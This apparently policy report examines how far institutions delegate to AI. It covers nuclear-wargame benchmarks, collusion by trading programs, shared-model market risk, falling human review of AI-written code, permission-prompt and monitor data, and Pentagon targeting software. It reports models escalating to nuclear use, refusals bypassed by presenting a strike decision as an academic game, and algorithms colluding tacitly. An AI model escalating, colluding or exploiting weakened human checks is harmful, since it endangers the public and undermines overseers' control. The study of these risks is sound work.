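The largest test so far used written scenarios instead of a game. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and put each resulting question to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 percent of the time. They recommended actual use less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

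This looks far more reassuring than Payne's result, but part of the gap is arithmetic. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, with two players choosing each turn. If each choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98^32 ≈ 48 percent

A low rate per answer can therefore mean a high rate per crisis. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules of Payne's game, the opponents' provocations and the choice of models.

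The models' inconsistency may matter more to an institution than their average answer, because a general who asked a question only once would not know that the next answer could be different. Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Models also chose nuclear options more often when they advised North Korea (31 percent of the time) than when they advised the United States (10 percent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because the countries' real nuclear doctrines differ too.

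### Which wargame results hold up

A government cannot use any of these studies to estimate how often an AI system would start a nuclear war. Only Lamparth and colleagues' game has human players for comparison. Most of the studies also leave out the advisers, allies and intelligence officers around a real leader, and the days in which a leader might reconsider. A model may also behave differently if it classifies a crisis as a game rather than as real.

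In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when researchers asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine models played. The game framing makes the results harder to apply to real crises, but it also suggests that refusals may be an unreliable safeguard, because military staffs routinely plan through exercises.

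A further problem arises in some games because a language model also decides what happens next. *Position*, a 2026 paper on wargames run with language models, warns that such a referee can cause escalation by the way it describes events. In Rivera and colleagues' study, the referee was GPT-3.5, which was also among the most escalatory players. *Position* argues that no such game should inform military planning without a safety case that outsiders can audit, although it considers the games useful as stress tests.

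These objections apply less to the differences between models, because every model in a study operates under the same rules. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated conflicts in which three models chose targets. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. An army's choice of model therefore affects how restrained its targeting is, even if the army has not tested for this.

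Models from the same company can also behave differently. In an informal test for a blog, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in none of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. Opus 5.5, from the same company, showed no such pattern.

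The finding that models are sensitive to instructions is also robust, since it appears with old and new models, in games and in single questions. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, accept that simulation results may not carry over to the battlefield. The evidence does support their modest conclusion that general-purpose models do not automatically show restraint when the stakes are high.

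### Trading programs that collude without talking

Market simulations have an advantage over wargames because economists can calculate what traders would earn by competing or by forming a cartel, giving them a baseline even without human players.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several trading programs have private information about an asset's value. The programs are much simpler than language models. Each uses reinforcement learning: it tries different orders, records the profit and gradually favours the orders that have earned the most. The programs ended up earning more than they would have by competing, although they could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate. Dou and colleagues found two ways this happens.

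The first resembles a cartel that punishes members who cheat. As an invented example, suppose two programs have information that an asset is worth $12 more than its price, and each unit either program buys raises the price by $1. Each program's profit is the number of units it buys times what remains of the $12 gap after both have bought.

| Units bought by A and B | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
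|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 (competition) | $8 | $16 | $16 |
| 3 and 3 (collusion) | $6 | $18 | $18 |
| 4.5 and 3 (A cheats) | $7.50 | $20.25 | $13.50 |

Both programs do better by buying 3 units each, but either could gain $2.25 by cheating and buying more. They can see the price but not each other's orders. During training, a program learns that large price rises tend to precede rounds in which everyone buys aggressively and profits are low. If cheating sets off two such rounds, the program that cheated loses $2 in each, and the $4 total exceeds its gain. So both settle on small orders. The people on the other side of these trades lose $36 a round instead of $32, and the price moves only half of the way to the asset's true value instead of two-thirds.

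This works only if the price reveals who is cheating. When other people's random trades move the price a lot, it does not, and a second mechanism takes over, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Random price movements affect a large order more than a small one. If the price moves by $5, a program that bought 3 units gains or loses $15, and one that bought 4 gains or loses $20. After a few unlucky losses, a program's estimate of the profit from large orders falls so low that it stops placing them, and the estimate is never corrected. A lucky streak has a less lasting effect, because the program keeps placing the order and its estimate returns to normal. All the programs come to avoid large orders in this way, so the result again looks like a cartel.

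US competition law usually requires an agreement between firms, and there is none here. Each bank could show that its program had learned only to make money.

These programs may need hundreds of thousands of rounds or more in a market whose rules stay fixed, and real markets change faster. A human trader or a newcomer with different software could also undercut them. But language models are already trained when they enter a market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models setting prices for competing firms quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that harmless-looking changes in their instructions affected how high prices went. The study concerned shop prices, not securities, but it shows that collusion does not always take too long to learn.

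### Markets of language models

Language models can also make a market work badly without colluding. Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (*Magentic Marketplace*, 2025) built an artificial market in which some AI agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool showed them the right businesses, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. Answering quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. If real shopping agents did the same, sellers would have good reason to spend money on speed rather than quality.

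The evidence on herding is more favourable to AI. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) repeated classic trading experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information than people had and so followed the crowd less, which suggests that AI advice could prevent some bubbles. However, the models did herd when they were instructed to maximise profit and following others was the profitable choice.

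Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) describes a simulated stock market in which the AI traders also followed whatever strategy their prompt gave them, whether or not it made money. Bubbles sometimes formed in this market.

### When many institutions run the same model

Herding means copying what other traders do. Two banks that run the same model can sell at the same moment without copying each other, because the model responds to the same news in the same way. The herding experiments give each trader different private information, so they will not reveal this kind of simultaneous selling.

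Suppose ten funds each hold the same stock, and each sells once the price has fallen by a set percentage. Each sale lowers the price by another percentage point. In one market, the funds use different software, and their thresholds are 2 percent, 4 percent and so on up to 20 percent. In the other, all ten use the same software and sell at 5 percent. The table shows the total fall in price after bad news.

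| Fall caused by the news | Total fall, different thresholds | Total fall, same threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 2% |
| 4% | 7% | 4% |
| 5% | 9% | 15% |
| 6% | 11% | 16% |

The market with identical software looks calmer until bad enough news makes every fund sell at once. Each fund could test its software alone and find that it adds only one point to a fall. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls such risks systemic because they arise from how systems interact, even if no single system behaves badly. Automated traders using far simpler rules amplified a sudden fall in the 2010 flash crash.

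The same model could end up advising both sides in a war. In Payne's games between copies of the same model, Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, while GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each model played itself only once, so these results are anecdotal. In Fitoussi's test, Claude struck China in 10 of 12 trials when it played the United States but never struck the United States when it played China, a difference that would matter to a Chinese commander relying on its advice.

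When Jensen and colleagues repeated their questions, copies of a model did not always agree. Some of that disagreement is useful in a market because not everyone sells at once. But institutions such as banks and armies have good reasons to remove it, since they want an adviser that answers the same question consistently. Lowering the temperature, as Elbaum and Panter recommend, makes each adviser more predictable, but it also makes advisers that share a model more likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

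## Records of use in business and finance

Business statistics and usage logs show how far institutions have handed work to AI, but they measure different things. An employee may have access to an AI system without ever opening it, or use it regularly but still make every decision herself. She may also delegate work to it, letting it act without approving each step, and her employer may have come to depend on it. There are good figures on regular use, but most figures on delegation come from companies that sell AI, and hardly anyone has measured dependence.

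### How many businesses use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In the survey that ended in early October 2026, 24.6 percent said they had, up from 17.3 percent in November 2025 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). In the same survey, the share was 40.7 percent among businesses with at least 250 employees (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

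Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable with later ones because the bureau had asked only about AI used to produce goods and services. By that measure, the share rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that broadening the question to cover any business function then raised measured use to about 18 percent.

A count of firms gives small and large firms equal weight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18 percent of firms using AI last winter accounted for 32 percent of employment. Workers also use AI that their employers may not know about. About 41 percent of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025 (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026).

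Narrower samples give much higher figures. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares two of them. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, and more than a third worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. In data from the payments company Ramp, 55.9 percent of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents the Ramp figure, which is more than double the Census Bureau's, as the share of "all businesses". The Census Bureau's survey is the best guide to the whole economy, and three-quarters of US businesses in it still report no recent use.

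### From asking to delegating

Companies that use AI increasingly use agents. In June 2026, OpenAI's agent, Codex, produced 64 percent of the output that business customers received from Codex and ChatGPT combined, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. OpenAI measures output in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Agents use many tokens per task, so this figure does not measure their share of the work. Use is also very uneven. The heaviest tenth of customers generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as typical customers, up from 2.6 times in January.

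*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10 percent of Codex users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. Someone managing that many agents can hardly follow every step each one takes.

Anthropic's logs are a more direct record of how much people supervise AI. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before each action by default, but users could turn the requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 or more did so in over 40 percent.

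Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when they saw fit, though the logs do not show whether they chose the right moments. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

By the summer of 2026, the permission requests had become nearly a formality. Users approved 97 percent of them, and 25 percent of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users had stopped checking, because most commands are harmless. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed, so they did push back when they had a whole plan to consider.

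Anthropic then tested how well people review commands. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project, and at some point replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) stopped it. An automated check that uses a model to judge each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers caught about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, which supports the suspicion that a long run of harmless requests makes reviewers less alert.

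The testers stopped only 6 commands that the automated check allowed, so using both would have caught 943 commands instead of 937 and missed the other 110.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits when agents run longer. The testers were also working on someone else's code with nothing at stake, so developers protecting their own systems might do better, though they would have to be more than six times as vigilant to match the software.

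In August Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team customers. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For everything else, a company that accepts the default relies on one AI system to supervise another from the same supplier.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers delegate much longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents finish their assigned work without human help. The figures below are as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

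| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate varied greatly by task. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned to agents. The success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned which tasks suit them, and it would understate the improvement if researchers assigned more ambitious tasks. In both groups, agents still failed at or needed help with more than half of the tasks. Someone at OpenAI had to identify those tasks, and the success rates do not show how carefully anyone checked the others.

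### Who still checks the code

Software is the best place to look for an answer, because programmers' tools record who wrote each change and who reviewed it. A programmer normally submits a change as a "pull request", and a colleague reads it before it goes into the product.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each one's output with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

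Pull requests per developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. attribute a rise of about 1.5-fold to each developer's own use of AI. The rest came from changes that affected all developers at once, which may or may not have involved AI. Developers do not seem to have met their pull-request target by splitting work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request became larger.

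The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The following numbers apply these rounded shares to every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

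| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People were doing more reviewing than before, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss defects, outages and hard-to-maintain code, so they rule out only a sudden drop in quality. The automated reviewers may have done the job as well as people had, but a company that reads less of its code is less likely to notice a fault that needs reversing.

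This was one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target, and a broader sample shows a weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for changes that did was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after adjustment for how much each contributor submitted. But among what the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents came into use, to below 30 percent.

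AI tools can increase the amount of code developers write by more than the amount of software they release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers recorded 180 percent more code changes. They worked on 50 percent more projects but released only 30 percent more software. In four large app stores, total use of newly launched apps did not rise.

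Demirer and colleagues explain this with a production model in which AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra AI output is useless without extra human effort. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is finished output, A is what AI contributes, H is human effort, and all three start at 1. If H stays the same, doubling A raises finished output by 21 percent. No increase in A, however large, can raise it by more than 26 percent.

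This is mildly reassuring about control, since it suggests that people still do some work between the writing of code and its release. But Demirer and colleagues inferred the human bottleneck from the pattern of output, without observing any code review. Weak demand for new software could produce a similar pattern. If reviewers are the bottleneck, a company that wants more releases has good reason to do without them, and the company in He's study had already partly done so.

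### Credit, trading and payments

Financial firms adopted AI early but, at least until recently, rarely let it make decisions alone. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and found that 75 percent already used AI. Of the AI uses they reported, 55 percent involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. These figures rely on the firms' own descriptions and predate the widespread use of AI agents.

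Central banks worry most about many firms relying on similar systems. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness shared by widely used models could lead many lenders to misjudge the same risk and misprice credit together. In trading, it feared that similar models would lead firms to sell at the same time. It also said that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The committee did not report that any of this had happened.

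Evidence on payments comes mainly from experiments. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) working paper, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) gave a language model simulated decisions about which payments a bank should send first and how much cash it should hold back. Its recommendations resembled those of a prudent cash manager. A bank might reasonably conclude that it could delegate the task, although a few invented scenarios cannot show how the model would behave on an unusual day.

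The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that most monitoring of AI adoption in finance was still at an early stage. Regulators lacked data and common definitions, so they would have difficulty determining how many banks rely on the same model.

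### A few suppliers

Most firms that use AI rent it. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided a third of all uses, up from 17 percent in 2022. The top three suppliers accounted for 44 percent of the suppliers that firms named for models and 73 percent of those they named for cloud computing. *The AI supply chain*, a BIS paper by Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), describes how the large technology companies have expanded from cloud computing into chips, data, models and applications. A bank that buys its model and its cloud service from different companies may therefore still rely on one company for both.

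When many firms rely on the same supplier, a failure affects more of them, but this does not prove that any particular firm would struggle to switch. A bank that could move to a rival model in a week depends on its supplier much less than one that has spent years building procedures around a single model's behavior.

American companies have also turned to Chinese models that anyone can download. The Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives criticised this in a November 2026 report. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026). Companies choose these models because they work well, cost little and are easy to adapt. The chairmen call their use a security risk and say that removing the models later would take years.

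If they are right, these companies already depend on the models in the sense used here. But the claim is a forecast by people who want the government to act soon. A record of how long an actual replacement took would make it more convincing. Downloading a model also protects a company from having its supplier switch the model off, because the copy runs on the company's own computers.

### Savings, mandates and debt

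Savings from AI are hard to find in the best-documented case, though companies usually expect them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Output rose much more slowly, so spending on the tool per pull request increased more than tenfold. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices.

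Managers also require staff to use AI. He and colleagues cite Shopify, which made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. In their own case study, the chief technology officer set a target that counted merged pull requests, whether or not anyone had read them, and gave engineers no credit for reviewing colleagues' code. Output barely changed when the target was announced but rose as individual developers used AI more, so the target seems to have mattered mainly because it got people to start using AI.

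The companies that supply AI have borrowed heavily and need customers to keep paying. *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), describes a shift from funding AI investment with profits to funding it with debt. Reuters (2026) reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that by late November the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Debt gives suppliers a reason to encourage heavier use and make switching difficult. If a supplier could not repay its lenders, the many institutions that rely on it could also lose service.

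### Why adoption figures do not show dependence

An institution can use AI constantly and still be able to stop. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Many of them could presumably still program without it, but more slowly. A bank might use one model for only a few minutes each night to decide which payments to block as fraudulent, yet be unable to open the next morning if the model failed. An adoption survey would count both the programmers and the bank as users, so it would not show this difference.

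How hard it is for a business to stop using AI depends partly on whether it still has people who can do the work. By that test, most American businesses were not yet dependent on AI last winter. Tabarrok quotes Census Bureau data in which 95.7 percent of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3 percent said employment had risen because of AI, and 2.0 percent said it had fallen. But most of these businesses did not use AI, and a firm can keep all its staff while they lose the skill or habit of working without it.

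OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade away to keep the best coding agents. The median researcher would rather give up 30 percent of the team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, than lose the agents. The question was hypothetical, and OpenAI sells such agents, but few other surveys have asked employees this.

As a rough estimate from the records of He's company, people there would have to comment on about 86 percent more pull requests than they do now to cover the same share as in early 2025, at the volume of April 2026. Otherwise, the company would have to accept less code to restore that level of human checking.

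## Records of use in the armed forces

Armed forces publish far less about how people check AI than software companies record about their code. The US public record consists mostly of orders, speeches by officials, and audits. The orders come from the White House and the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since late 2025.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for making the armed forces "AI-first". He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells commanders that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He does not define alignment, but if he means what AI researchers usually mean, he is accepting some chance that the systems will not do what their users intend.

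The strategy aims to field new frontier models within 30 days of public release and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Unless a supplier shares a model early, that leaves the Pentagon at most 30 days to test the final version. Hegseth also lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are policy, not law, so the board might formally be able to waive parts of them.

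Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services. A supplier that accepts these terms cannot forbid a use that the law allows, which was the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A reasonable democratic argument for the terms is that voters can remove a government but not a software company. But the terms also leave the law as the only outside limit, and there is little law on military AI.

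The strategy's measures of success may matter as much as its deadlines. Officials must track how fast AI reaches units, how much people use it and what it contributes to missions. Future funding depends mainly on usage and mission impact, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI risk losing money. The unclassified text contains no measure of how often people catch an AI system's mistakes, so an officer who slows a system down to check it will look worse on the measures used to decide funding. The engineers whose company counted finished code changes but gave no credit for reviewing them were in a similar position.

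### The June 2026 memorandum

President Donald Trump extended the push to all national-security agencies on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rests on four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
- Adaptation: they should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own where that won't do.
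- Assurance: the systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for this.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, which is close to what this report means by control. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. The Pentagon had set its 30-day fielding target almost nine months before that deadline, when the government had not yet settled how to test AI.

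Despite its broad name, the memorandum's accountability pillar covers only the rights of Americans. It does not specify who is responsible for a strike on the wrong building. Ordinary military law still applies to such a strike, but the memorandum adds nothing to that law.

Trump also ordered agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must try to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though waivers of up to a year are possible. Commanders have good reason to want these restrictions, because a supplier that could switch off a targeting system in wartime could stop operations that rely on it. But the restrictions also remove a check on the system's errors. If a supplier discovered that its model was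 misidentifying ambulances, it could warn the Pentagon but could not shut the model down.

The rule protects the armed forces from their suppliers but does not make them less dependent on the software. A unit that has forgotten how to plan without a system still can't plan when the system breaks, no matter who can turn it off.

In *Speed Over Caution* (2026), *Small Wars Journal*, a publication on irregular warfare, interprets the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing caution to prioritizing speed. The privacy group EPIC goes further in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the administration of giving "lip service" to constitutional rights. The journal's description seems fair because most of the memorandum's deadlines concern getting AI into use, though it also contains real testing duties.

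### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define which levels are appropriate.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out shortly before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. Many people nonetheless believe that the directive requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that anyone who wants to develop an autonomous weapon must pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. Cyber weapons are exempt.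 Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the experiments on identifying aircraft, ran the Pentagon office behind the revision. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

In his memorandum, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and told him to review it every year. No updated version seems to have appeared publicly by early December. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the most urgent problem is that nobody agrees on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

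Whatever the update contains, it may not affect the military AI that people use most, because the directive governs weapons. Software that recommends a target to an officer, who then orders the strike, is a decision-support system, and most of the review for autonomous weapons does not apply to it.

### From sensor data to a proposed target

The best-known such software is the Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to make sense of more drone video than analysts could watch. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes Maven's core function in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). The software detects and identifies objects in images and video, then directs analysts to unusual or important activity in near real time.

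Suppose a drone films a vehicle under trees. An image-recognition model marks it as a probable missile launcher. The platform combines the image with data such as intercepted radio signals and earlier sightings at the same place. An analyst looks at the combined record and proposes the vehicle as a target. Software can then compare the aircraft and missiles that are close enough to hit it, and a commander decides whether to strike.

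Each step can introduce an error that carries into the next. If each of four steps were right 98 percent of the time (an invented figure) and errors were independent, the chain would be right about 92 percent of the time. The commander at the end sees a tidy file with a location and a picture, but unless somebody checks for them, she does not see the school bus that the model failed to mark or the old database entry that made a clinic look like a barracks.

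The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official. Mazol linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened access across the whole service from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

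The systems Maven has replaced and the range of its uses are better indicators of dependence than its number of users. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Once a command retires those systems and their operators move on, switching Maven off becomes harder. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the platform has also spread beyond targeting to logistics, readiness and budgeting, so a failure would now affect offices that have nothing to do with air strikes.

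In March, the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September, a status that gives a system a lasting place in the budget. This protects the system from a sudden loss of funding but also makes it harder to drop. The January strategy, however, requires modular designs so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. How well that would work for a platform with 100,000 users has not been tested.

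### How long an officer has for each target

Stanley said that Maven helped the armed forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran campaign, or about 342 a day, and called the result "magic on the battlefield". The number alone does not show how much the software contributed, since coalition aircraft carried out tens of thousands of strikes in about six weeks of the 1991 Gulf War without anything like it. Maven may have changed the number of people needed, the speed of each decision or the choice of targets, but Stanley's figure does not show which.

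It does allow a rough calculation of how much time people could have had for review. If n officers each spend h hours a day checking targets, k officers must check each one, and the system proposes P targets a day, then the minutes available for each check are

t = (60 × n × h) ÷ (k × P)

The Pentagon has not published n, h or k for the campaign, so these values are illustrative. Suppose each officer has six hours a day for this work after briefings and other duties, and two officers must check every proposal.

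| Officers | Situation | Proposals a day | Minutes per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Average day, every proposal leads to a strike | 342 | 16 |
| 30 | A day three times as busy | 1,026 | 5 |
| 30 | Average day, one proposal in four leads to a strike | 1,368 | 4 |
| 30 | Busy day, one proposal in four leads to a strike | 4,104 | 1.3 |
| 300 | Average day, every proposal leads to a strike | 342 | 158 |
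| 300 | Busy day, one proposal in four leads to a strike | 4,104 | 13 |

The estimated review time per proposal ranges from more than two and a half hours to little more than a minute, depending on assumptions about the staff, so the campaign's pace alone doesn't show whether review was careful or careless. The busiest days are the most worrying, because an army can add proposals much faster than it can add trained officers.

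An average also hides differences between targets. Sixteen minutes could be ample for an airfield that planners had studied for years before the war, since they need only confirm that nothing has changed. It could be far too little for a truck that appeared an hour ago, because the officer has no such history to draw on and may have to decide before the truck drives away.

The most useful missing number is how often officers rejected the software's proposals. The same 13,000 strikes could have come from 52,000 proposals, of which officers rejected 75 percent, or from 13,130, of which they rejected 1 percent, in which case the software would in effect have chosen the targets.

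The rejection rate would have to be published alongside an estimate of how many proposals were wrong. Rejecting 1 percent of proposals is excellent if those were the only wrong ones, but dreadful if 10 percent were wrong. To estimate the error rate, the Pentagon would have to give a random sample of proposals to analysts who had not seen the first decision. It could then publish both percentages without revealing any targets.

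### Chatbots, agents and reports to Congress

Far more people use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial language models, than use Maven. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million (ChatAI, *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*). The count presumably includes people who logged in only once. The portal started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Having three suppliers should make the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them for office work.

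Much of that work is harmless, but using AI to draft reports to Congress bears on accountability. Michael said AI can draft a report in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of reports Congress requires from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. If every report matched Michael's example, AI would save about 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 150 full-time employees.

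Many of these reports probably deserve no more than five hours. But they are one way elected legislators find out what the armed forces are doing, and writing one is useful partly because it makes an official read the papers. An official who has only skimmed a draft will find it harder to answer questions about it. If legislators' staff then use AI to summarise the report, there may be nobody on either side who has read the evidence.

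AI agents could take over longer chains of work. Agent Network, one of the seven projects in the January strategy, is to develop agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Another project, Enterprise Agents, is to develop agents for office work. GAO's sample of AI projects included agents as well as automatic target recognition, so work on agents has moved past the planning stage, though how far is unclear. Directive 3000.09 exempts cyber operations, so an agent that chose a computer network and attacked it without further human action would not need the senior review that an autonomous drone needs.

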